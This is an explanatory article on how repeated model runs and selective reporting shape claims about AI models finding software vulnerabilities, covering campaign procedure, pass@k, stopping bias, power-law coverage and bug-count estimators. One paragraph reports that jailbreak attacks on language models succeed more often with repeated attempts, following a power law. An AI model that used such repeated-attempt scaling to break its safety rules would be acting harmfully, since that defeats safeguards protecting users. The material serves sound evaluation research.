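# AI models that search for software vulnerabilities: how repeated runs and selective reporting affect the claims

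## How a model searches for vulnerabilities and where results get selected

Large language models can read a program's source code, run the program, and report places where an attacker could break it. AI laboratories now use them to look for security flaws in widely used software, and publish the results to get the flaws fixed and to show what a new model can do. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

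OpenBSD's developers have since patched that flaw, so it was real. It is harder to judge what the finding shows about the model, because that depends on how many times Anthropic ran the model, on which software, and how it chose the flaws it described.

### The basic terms

A bug is a mistake in a program, and most bugs are not security risks. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit, with harm to the product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A bug can become a vulnerability years after it was written. Mythos Preview found an example in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for much of the internet. The bug dated from 2003 and was harmless until 2010, when a reorganisation of the surrounding code made it a vulnerability.

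A zero-day is a previously unknown vulnerability. An N-day is one that is public but that many users have not yet patched. Carlini and colleagues prefer to test models on zero-days because a model cannot have memorised the answer from its training data. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. This section is about finding vulnerabilities, which is a separate skill from building exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear jump in building exploits but an uncertain one in finding vulnerabilities.

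Severity ratings usually follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. In its current version, scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical, according to *Vulnerability Metrics* from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NVD adds that the score does not measure risk, since a severe flaw in a program that nobody runs poses no danger. The label "high-severity" also doesn't show who assigned the rating. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) distinguishes between severity ratings assigned by Claude, by an outside security firm, and by the maintainer (the person or team responsible for the software).

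A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public catalogue entry with an identifier, so that people can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Such records are somewhat weaker than proof, though people often treat them as proof. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program need only "reasonable evidence" to assign an identifier, and they should err on the side of assigning one when they cannot reach a clear decision. Anyone may dispute a record later, and the organisation that issued it may reject it.

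Most finders do not publish a vulnerability immediately. In coordinated disclosure, as described in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, who checks the report and prepares a fix before the public is told. The agreed silence is called the embargo period. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for reports sent before 2027. From 1 January 2027, the target falls to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. After a patch appears, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. At any given time, a laboratory with a productive model therefore has many findings that it cannot responsibly publish.

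### One campaign, step by step

Carlini and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to follow. They use a simple scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it code, tools and instructions and collects its reports.

The search runs in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection, that holds the target program and its source code. The model first rates every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that takes in raw data from the internet or checks users' passwords might get a 5. The search then starts with the highest-scoring files and works down the list.

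Each file gets its own copy of the model, with a one-paragraph prompt that is essentially a request to find a security vulnerability in the program. The model reads the code, identifies a possible bug, runs the program to test for it, adds debugging code if that helps, and repeats. When it finishes, it either reports that it found no bug or submits a report with an input that triggers the bug and the steps to reproduce it. Each attempt, from prompt to final answer, is one run. All the runs on a target or set of targets, including those that found nothing, make up a campaign.

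A final copy of the model reviews the reports and has to confirm whether each bug is "real and interesting". This step removes bugs that are technically valid but would matter only to a few users in unusual circumstances. The remaining bugs are still candidates, which nobody outside the campaign has checked. People then triage them by reproducing the problem, removing duplicates and rating the severity. A candidate counts as a confirmed finding once an outside firm or the maintainer judges it real, and it is always worth asking which of the two judged it.

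Each run concentrates on a different file, so most of a thousand runs over a project start away from the file that contains a given bug. Dividing one bug by a thousand runs therefore gives the rate at which the whole campaign found it, which may be far below the chance that a run pointed at the right file would find it. Carlini and colleagues give the total for OpenBSD but don't break it down by file, so that chance is unknown.

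Running a model many times to find a vulnerability is a legitimate way to search. Fuzzing, the standard automated technique, feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for a crash, and it is accepted even though most inputs find nothing. A defender who can afford a thousand runs can fix whatever they find. An attacker can pay for them too, and needs only one to succeed. CERT/CC writes, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." The full set of runs, including the successes, is the right evidence for what a determined group could do with a model and a budget. Reporting a successful run without the number of attempts becomes a problem when readers take that run as typical.

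### Five points of selection

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when someone chooses results to report because they were successful. The usual safeguard is to give a denominator, which is the total number of runs, candidates, reviewed candidates, or targets that the successes came from. In a vulnerability campaign, selection happens at five points, and a denominator for one does not correct for selection at the others.

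Selection begins with the choice of targets. Carlini and colleagues mostly present memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, partly because such bugs are easy to verify and partly because their team knows them well. A tool named AddressSanitizer detects these errors automatically and so serves as a crash oracle, which means a reported crash can be checked without human judgement. A near-absence of false alarms under those conditions is weak evidence about how the model handles flaws in, for example, the logic of a login page, where no such tool can check the findings. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie warn that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and probably do worse on medical devices or industrial control systems. But big open-source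 projects can also be harder targets, because experts have searched them for decades and the easy bugs are mostly gone.

Results can also be selected by choosing which runs to count. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand, and Carlini and colleagues say the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. The same problem can be harder to see in benchmarks. OpenAI, as quoted by Epoch AI, makes 16 attempts at each of certain hacking exercises, then calculates the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts "over the best set of rollouts" (runs). If someone picked that set after seeing the results, the score is higher than 12 attempts fixed in advance would earn, but the phrase is ambiguous and may not mean that.

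People cannot check everything the model reports, so someone also has to choose which candidates to review. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 real. Anthropic calls the resulting 94.2% a true positive rate, but it covers only the reviewed sixth of the candidates, and those of critical and high severity get priority for review. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that Echo, a software supply-chain company, raised the same objection to an earlier count, saying that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample and that the percentage might therefore describe only the best ones. The unreviewed candidates could be nearly as good or much worse. Anthropic explains that the rate also includes real bugs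 that someone else had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, and it calls the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact.

Publication narrows the selection further. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found, and Carlini and colleagues chose three "particularly interesting" bugs to describe in detail, one of which they left anonymous because it was still unpatched. Most of this narrowing is due to the embargo, since publishing more would do harm. As a partial remedy, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a fingerprint that lets anyone check later that the document existed on the date claimed and has not changed since. Anthropic never removes a hash from the list, even when it withdraws the finding, so it is hard to drop embarrassing findings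 quietly. The hashes don't help with the earlier choices, because a run that found nothing doesn't produce one.

The last choice is which comparison to highlight. The most quoted figure from April is that Mythos Preview produced working exploits for Firefox vulnerabilities 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, did so twice. According to Help Net Security, each model had five attempts at each of 50 already known vulnerabilities, with the browser's sandbox and other outer defences removed. The test therefore measured how well the models build exploits, not how well they find vulnerabilities. These conditions are easily lost in retelling. Even Schneier and Lie, who were criticising Anthropic's openness, wrote of "181 usable attacks" built from vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, when Opus 4.6 had found them. Carlini and colleagues also gave each model one run at each of roughly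 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. In the two mildest of five grades, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview did a little over twice as well on this measure, compared with about ninety times as well on the Firefox test, although only Mythos Preview reached the most serious grade, on ten targets.

The setup around the model can change the numbers just as much. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 copies of Mythos Preview that shared a forum found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 projects, while copies working separately found 21. This thirteenfold difference can't all be credited to cooperation, because the cooperating group used about four times as many tokens (27 million against 6.5 million) and made roughly half of its finds in parts of the code where the separate copies had not been told to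 look. Within the parts both groups searched, Anthropic considers the two methods similarly efficient per vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both sets, so a report on just one setup would give a quite different picture of what the model finds than a report on the other.

### Four claims in one headline

Suppose a reader sees a headline that an AI model has found a 27-year-old flaw in a famously secure system, and thousands of other flaws. The reader may take this as any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

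The easiest claim to establish is that a bug exists. Either an input that reliably triggers it or a patch from the maintainer is enough, no matter how many runs failed.

To support a claim about how often the model finds such bugs, evaluators have to count every run, including the failures, on targets chosen before the results came in. They also have to report what the model was given to work with and how many false alarms it raised, since a model that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every real bug. Schneier and Lie were making this point when they called the April examples a "highlight reel". They wanted the error rate of the model's output before weaker reports were filtered out.

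Showing that one model searches better than another requires running both on the same targets with the same scaffold and budget. A rise in the number of bugs found is not enough. Epoch AI found that high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations in May 2026 exceeded the 2025 baseline by 262%. This spike coincides with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in credits that Anthropic put into Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to the model. With the same funding, earlier models might have found many of the same bugs.

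"Thousands more" is an extrapolation, so its reliability depends on the sample. By April, human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this held for the remaining findings, they had over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. However, they say they sent the highest-severity bugs to the reviewers, and the remaining findings may not resemble those. By November, outside firms had judged 6,009 candidates to be real, which supports the claim of thousands of real bugs without extrapolation. That count covers all severities, so it does not establish how many are critical, and it does not measure how many bugs the search never reached.

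## What repeated runs do to a success rate

A model's per-run success rate, p, is the probability that a single run on a given target finds a particular bug. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from the number of runs and successes. The estimate describes the whole setup, including the scaffold. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, note that changing the prompt, resource limit or scoring rule changes what an evaluation measures.

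### The chance of at least one success

A single run misses the bug with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others, then all k runs miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular bug, a hundred runs have a 9.5% chance of finding it, a thousand runs have a 63% chance, and it takes about 3,000 runs to reach 95%. In sets of a thousand runs, 37% find nothing, another 37% find the bug exactly once, and the remaining 26% find it more than once.

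The formula assumes that p is the same in every run, which isn't true of the file-by-file search that Carlini and colleagues describe. Suppose that in a campaign of 1,000 runs, one run starts in the right file and has an even chance of finding the bug, while the other 999 have no chance. The campaign succeeds half the time, but putting the average rate of 0.05% per run into the formula gives 39%. So the average rate alone doesn't determine a campaign's chance of success.

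### What a count of successes shows about p

Suppose a campaign of 1,000 identical runs finds a bug exactly once. The natural estimate of p is 0.1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. If p were at the lower end, the campaign would have a 2.5% chance of finding the bug at all, and if p were at the upper end, it would have a 2.5% chance of finding it at most once. The two ends differ by a factor of about 220, so a single success gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

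If 1,000 runs find nothing, p could still be above zero. The largest rate reasonably compatible with n failures is the one at which n straight failures would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, or about 0.3% for 1,000 runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect might be if no patient in a trial had it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that an unobserved side effect may still exist.

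For 1,000 failed runs the upper bound is 0.3%, so a model that failed a thousand times could have a higher p than one that succeeded once in a thousand, and comparing the two would be nearly worthless. Small evaluations have the same problem with rare bugs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of model and target. That is reasonable for the success rates of 25% to 85% in its experiments, but all 30 runs would miss a bug with p = 1% about 74% of the time.

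### Why a success means little without the number of runs

Suppose one model has a p = 1% chance of finding a certain bug in each run, and another has p = 0.01%. A laboratory announces that one of them found the bug, without saying which. The strength of the evidence that it was the first model is the ratio of the two models' probabilities of finding the bug at least once in k runs, and this ratio depends on k.

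| Runs (k) | Chance of at least one success at p = 1% | Chance at p = 0.01% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 64 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

A success in a single run favours the better model by 100 to 1, but at least one success in 10,000 runs favours it by only about 1.6 to 1, which is weak evidence. If the laboratory keeps running the model until it succeeds, either model will eventually do so, and the announcement gives no information about which one was used. A reader who doesn't know k, the number of runs, cannot tell which row of the table applies.

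Reporting the number of successes as well as the number of runs restores most of the lost information. In 10,000 runs, the better model would find the bug about 100 times and the weaker one about once. Exactly one success in 10,000 runs would therefore be overwhelming evidence that the laboratory had used the weaker model, even though knowing only that at least one run succeeded would slightly favour the better one.

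### Stopping at the first success

An accurate count of runs and successes can still give a misleading success rate if the team decides when to stop based on the results. Suppose a team runs a model until it first finds the bug, on run N, and reports a success rate of 1/N. If the true success rate per run, p, is 1%, the reported rate would average about 4.7% over many campaigns.

The exaggeration comes from lucky campaigns. One campaign in a hundred succeeds on its first run, so its reported rate is 100%, which adds one percentage point to the average. About one campaign in ten succeeds within the first ten runs, and those campaigns contribute 2.9 of the 4.7 points. Unlucky campaigns can't balance them out, because no estimate can fall below zero. The exact average is p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm, so the exaggeration grows as the true success rate p falls. It is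 about fivefold at p = 1%, sevenfold at 0.1% and ninefold at 0.01%.

Fixing the number of runs in advance removes the bias. A team that wants to stop early can run until it reaches a chosen number of successes r, where r is at least two, and report (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of runs. This estimate averages exactly p, the true success rate. If a team stops at the first success, N averages 1/p, so the team can report N as an unbiased estimate of how many runs a success takes, but 1/N is a biased estimate of the success rate.

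### Reporting the best of several settings

Teams rarely test just one prompt or scaffold. Suppose a team tries ten prompts, each with 100 runs, on a target where every prompt truly succeeds half the time. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is roughly how far chance typically moves it. If the team reports only the highest of the ten rates, the reported rate will average 57.7%. The extra 7.7 points come from chance, because the prompts are equally good. Choosing the better of two prompts would add 2.8 points on average, and choosing the best of a hundred would add about 12.5.

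Public rankings of chatbots have the same problem. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The leaderboard let some companies test many private versions and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. To measure the effect of luck, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company that could choose between the two would have published the higher score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the test with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of other companies.

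Some settings are better than others, so choosing the best one is sensible when the aim is to find bugs. To measure its success rate, though, the team should choose the setting using one batch of runs and then test it again on a fresh batch. The second rate will not include the luck that helped the setting score highest in the first batch.

### The cost of a discovery

If each run costs c on average and has probability p of finding a bug, the expected cost of finding it is c/p, because the search takes 1/p runs on average. With c = $10 and p = 1/1,000, finding the bug costs an average of $10,000, including about $10 for the successful run. About one search in twenty would need more than 3,000 runs and cost over $30,000. The figure of under $50 for the run that found the OpenBSD flaw is an estimate of c, not of c/p.

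Human review adds to the cost of each discovery. If a share f of runs produces a candidate and checking each candidate costs v, the expected cost per discovery rises to (c + fv)/p. In the same example, if one run in twenty produces a candidate and each check costs $100, the cost per discovery rises from $10,000 to $15,000. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines cost per success as total cost, including failed attempts and review, divided by the number of successes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) asks that vulnerability reports include the number of runs and the cost of the failed ones, since a report that lists only confirmed vulnerabilities doesn't show how much failed search it took to find them.

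A cheap model run several times can also solve more problems than an expensive one run once, for less money. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested models on 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark that checks repairs with automatic tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 29.6% with five attempts, which cost $10.80 in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt at each, for $51. These models are now old, but the arithmetic holds for newer ones. A buyer who cares only about the total cost may be right to ignore the number of runs.

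### pass@k, and the chance that every run succeeds

Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k runs pass@k. For a single target it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and for a benchmark it is the average over all the targets. Putting a measured value of p into the formula gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose again that p = 1/1,000 and the team makes 1,000 runs. The true pass@1,000 is 63%, but in 37% of campaigns the team sees no success and estimates both p and pass@1,000 as zero. Campaigns with several successes don't make up for this, because no estimate can exceed 100%. The average estimate is about 47%.

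Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard correction. Make n runs, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, s. Then consider every possible group of k runs that someone could pick from the n, and work out what share of those groups contains no success. If C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to pick k things from n, the estimate is

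pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

With 10 runs and 2 successes, for example, there are 252 groups of five runs, and 56 of them contain no success. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The obvious method, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, would give 67%.

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. If n equals k, there is only one possible group, so the estimate is 100% when any run succeeded and 0% when none did. A thousand runs then provide only a single yes-or-no result for pass@1,000. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per problem and did not go beyond k = 100. Their Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one run each and 70.2% with 100. They also found that the best temperature (a setting for how random the output is) depends on k. For one of their smaller models, 0.2 worked best for a single run and 0.8 for a hundred, because only the most successful run counts, so variety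 helps. A laboratory that tunes its setup for large campaigns may therefore get worse results from single runs than it could.

pass@k also takes for granted that someone can recognise the successful run. Automatic tests do this for code, and a crash oracle does it for memory errors. Without such a tool, the extra successes can stay buried among failures. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. When the researchers had to choose one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A vulnerability search has a similar difficulty when people must check each candidate, because more runs bring in more false alarms as well as more bugs.

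*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, because a customer-service assistant needs to be right every time. For one target, pass^k equals p^k, and its unbiased estimate is C(s, k) / C(n, k). At p = 50% and k = 3, pass@3 is 87.5% and pass^3 is 12.5%, so a laboratory's choice of measure greatly changes the rate it reports. An attacker who needs a single exploitable bug cares about pass@k, but a maintainer who plans to scan each new release once and wants to be sure of catching a dangerous mistake needs p itself to be high.

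Published figures for the two measures are often closer together than this example suggests. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 31% of a group of 48 tasks on all three attempts and 54% on at least one. If every task had the same p, a pass^3 of 31% would imply p = 68% and a pass@3 of 97%. The actual results imply that some tasks were easy for the model and others were nearly impossible.

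### Why success across many targets follows a power law

Bugs differ in the same way. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether an AI system could reproduce 100 known bugs in the Linux kernel. It reproduced 56 in the first run and 52 in an identical second run. Together the two runs reproduced 63, a third attempt at the failures added one, and further attempts added none. If every bug had had the same 54% chance of being reproduced, two runs would have reproduced about 79 and three about 90. Results are similarly uneven when the task is to find unknown bugs. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one.

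This unevenness explains a regularity that Brown and colleagues found when they gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Coverage, their term for the share of problems solved at least once, rose smoothly with the number of attempts, often over several orders of magnitude. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from solving 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems to solving 7.1%. The formula exp(a × k^b), with a and b fitted to the data, described most of the curves but fitted one set of formal mathematics problems poorly. But the Pythia models solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts, which by the rule of three puts p below about 0.03% on each.

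In that formula, the negative logarithm of coverage follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to a fixed power of k. When coverage is high, this value nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. The power law is surprising because the chance that all k runs fail on any single problem is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. At p = 50%, ten runs leave a 0.1% chance of failure, and a hundred runs leave practically none.

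*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the power law comes from. After k runs, a model has probably solved the problems whose per-run success rate p is well above 1/k, and probably not those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. Every tenfold increase in runs lowers that threshold tenfold, and how many more problems the model solves depends on how many lie between the old threshold and the new one.

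Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average of (1 − p)^k is then 1/(k + 1), so ten runs leave 9% of the problems unsolved, a hundred leave 1%, and a thousand leave 0.1%. If hard problems are more common than that, the unsolved share falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the negative logarithm of coverage falls as k^(−b) for large k, and that the converse holds under mild conditions. With b = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in runs cuts the unsolved share only tenfold.

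The explanation also accounts for an exception. In experiments on jailbreaking, where someone tries to get a model to break its safety rules, most models followed a power law, but attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would allow. Every prompt worked on that model within the allowed number of attempts, so the data contained no tail of nearly impossible prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate.

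A large vulnerability campaign is therefore likely to keep finding new bugs long after it has found the easy ones, but at a falling rate. A bug that first appears after thousands of runs on the same code probably has a low chance of being found in any single run, and a second campaign of the same size might well miss it. Estimating how many bugs remain unfound requires data on how often each known bug was found.

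### Predicting a large campaign from a small one

Running a model thousands of times on every target is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict pass@k from fewer runs. The simplest method is to plot the results for small k on logarithmic scales and extend the line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. The points all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The slope at small k can also differ from the slope at large k. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

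Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p varies between problems. They assume p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to the number of successes on each problem. They also give extra runs to the hardest problems, because those determine the results at large k. This method was more accurate than the earlier ones for k up to 1,000 when checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem. But 10,000 attempts are too few to measure a rate below about one in 10,000, so the method's accuracy on rarer successes is unknown. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a line only to the ten prompts most likely to produce the behaviour being forecast, and acknowledges that the forecast is sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test.

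Singh and Singh show that better curve fitting can't solve part of the difficulty. Suppose a model gets one run on each of a million bugs, and half of the runs succeed. If p is 50% for every bug, a few more runs would find nearly all of them. If the model always finds half of the bugs and never finds the others, more runs would add nothing. The data would look the same either way, and testing another million bugs once each wouldn't tell the two possibilities apart. Except in special cases, n runs per target determine average pass@k only up to k = n. Beyond that, the forecast depends on an assumption about how p varies between targets.

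A small number of runs can leave the failure rate after many runs very uncertain. Singh and Singh used public data from Brown and colleagues to test how precisely 16 runs per problem could determine the failure rate after 1,000, meaning the share of problems still unsolved. For Llama-3-8B on one set of mathematics problems, the 16 runs were consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 0.09% to 17%, and the full data put it at 6.7%. Across the four cases they studied, the highest failure rate consistent with the 16 runs was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. They also tried the beta-distribution method with 64 runs per problem. In three cases it came fairly close, predicting failure rates 6% to 43% above their central estimates. In the fourth, its prediction was at least 85 times too low. Nearly all the remaining failures in that set of 127 problems came from one problem, which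 the model solved only 13 times in 10,000 runs.

The four cases were chosen for contrast, so they don't show how often such forecasts go wrong. The failure is still worrying for vulnerability research, because a bug that experts have missed for decades can fairly be described as a single very hard target among many easy ones. Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators report direct measurements separately from forecasts and give the range of answers that the data alone allow.

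### What runs on one bug reveal about other bugs

A thousand runs on one bug can measure p for that bug quite well if successes are not too rare. They provide very little information about other bugs, because p varies so much between them. A laboratory can easily overlook this when it adds up all its runs and treats the total as its sample size.

In the first two runs on each of the 100 Linux kernel bugs, the model succeeded both times on 45. If every bug had the same success rate, the expected number would be only about 29. The difference suggests that success rates varied between bugs with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. Suppose a team has 1,000 runs to estimate the average success rate on bugs of this kind. One run on each of 1,000 randomly chosen bugs would give a standard error of 1.6 points. A hundred runs on each of ten bugs would give 13 points, no better than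 one run on each of about 16 bugs. If the team used all 1,000 runs on one bug, the error would be about 40 points, and more runs would hardly reduce it. These figures come from a single experiment with known bugs, but whenever success rates vary widely between bugs, repeating runs on the same bugs improves the estimate less than testing new ones.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a related mistake in tests of code generation, where some evaluators count the test cases for one program as separate attempts to write it. The pass@k metric requires independent attempts at the same task.

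Runs on the same bug are not always independent. If a run leaves notes or altered files that a later run can use, the later run has a different chance of success, and the formulas for pass@k no longer apply. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their forecasts for this reason. The copies of Mythos Preview that shared a forum in Anthropic's experiment were not independent either, so nobody could predict their joint results by measuring one copy alone.

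Even runs that share no information come from the same model, so they tend to miss the same kinds of bugs. Suppose that before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model finds a certain kind of bug in 1% of runs, and a 90% chance that it can't find it. The average success rate is one in a thousand, as in the first example, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 runs is only 10%, compared with 63% in that example. If the first 1,000 runs all fail, the evaluator should conclude that the model almost certainly can't find the bug, and that another 1,000 runs with the same setup would waste money.

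## Estimating how many bugs a search has missed

A laboratory that searches unfamiliar code can't tell how many bugs its model has missed, because nobody knows how many the code contains. Fifty confirmed findings could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. Tests on a known bug avoid this problem, because an evaluator can count the runs that find it.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a rainforest, and they deal with it by looking at how often they find the same species again. Similarly, the larger the share of a second search's bugs that the first search missed, the more bugs are probably still undiscovered.

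### Two searches of the same code

The simplest method is called capture–recapture. An ecologist catches n1 fish in a lake, tags them and releases them. A later catch of n2 fish includes m with tags. If the tagged share of the second catch matches the tagged share of the whole lake, then m/n2 = n1/N, where N is the total number of fish. Therefore:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

For software, two reviewers can take the place of the two catches. Say one finds 20 bugs and the other finds 15, with 6 bugs on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 20, or 30%. If that reviewer finds 30% of all bugs, then the 15 bugs are 30% of a total of 50. The two reviewers found 29 different bugs between them, so they missed an estimated 21.

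With so few shared bugs, the estimate is rough. Five shared bugs would have given a total of 60, and seven would have given 43. With no shared bugs, the formula gives no finite estimate.

A bigger problem is that the method treats all bugs as equally easy to find. A program might contain 100 easy bugs, each of which a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding, and 900 hard ones, each with a 1% chance. Two reviewers would each find about 59 bugs and would share about 25, nearly all of them easy. The formula would give a total of about 139, although the program contains 1,000. High overlap may therefore just mean that both reviewers found mostly easy bugs.

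### Bugs that turn up only once

When there are many reports, the bugs found least often provide most of the information about how many were missed. A search that found a bug only once could easily have missed it, and probably did miss others like it. Bugs found thirty times add little to the estimate because almost any search would have found them.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new bug is f1/n, where n is the number of reports and f1 is the number of bugs reported exactly once. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) traces the method to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. If one of the n reports is picked at random, the chance that no other report describes the same bug is f1/n. Such a report would have been new to someone who had read only the others, so the same fraction estimates the chance that the next report will be new. If a search produces 50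 reports and 12 of them describe bugs that no other report mentions, the next report has about a 24% chance of describing a new bug.

That is different from the share of bugs still missing. A thousand bugs that are each extremely hard to find might together account for only 1% of future reports.

To estimate the number of missing bugs, the statistician Anne Chao also used f2, the number of bugs reported exactly twice. If there are N bugs and each turns up λ times on average, the expected number that never turn up is N × e^(−λ). The expected number that turn up once is that figure times λ, and the expected number that turn up twice is that figure times λ²/2. Squaring the second quantity and dividing by twice the third gives back the first:

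missing bugs ≈ f1² / (2 × f2)

Suppose the 50 reports in the example describe 25 different bugs, with 12 reported once and 6 reported twice. The formula gives 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 missing bugs, for a total of 37. If some bugs are harder to find than others, the true number missing tends to be higher, so Chao presented the result as a lower bound. Böhme explains that the result is a fair estimate of the total only when the undetected bugs and those seen once are about equally hard to find.

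### Fuzzing as a survey of species

Böhme's framework, Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species, applies these methods to fuzzing. Each input that the fuzzer generates corresponds to an animal, and its species is whatever property the tester cares about, such as the memory error it triggers. In the experiments, Böhme counted the paths that inputs take through a program's code, because bugs are too rare to measure a campaign's progress.

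One campaign ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had come up once and 70 twice. By the Good–Turing estimate, each further input had a 7 in a million chance of finding a new path, which meant one new path every minute and a half. The Chao formula gave an estimate of about 1,430 paths not yet found, so AFL had found roughly 78% of the estimated total. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had come up once and 42 twice. Finding a new path would now take about 15 minutes, and the estimated share found had risen to 98%.

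The 12-hour estimate implied a total of about 6,370 paths, well above the 5,408 that Böhme estimated at the end of the week. The 24-hour estimate implied about 5,200, fewer than the 5,392 that AFL went on to find.

Böhme also used Good–Turing to put an upper limit on the risk from bugs that a campaign hasn't found. If no input has crashed the program so far, the first one that does will belong to a new species. The chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability therefore can't exceed the chance that it belongs to a new species. This holds only for inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors its crash oracle can detect. The limit is also for a single input, and AFL was trying about 1,500 a second.

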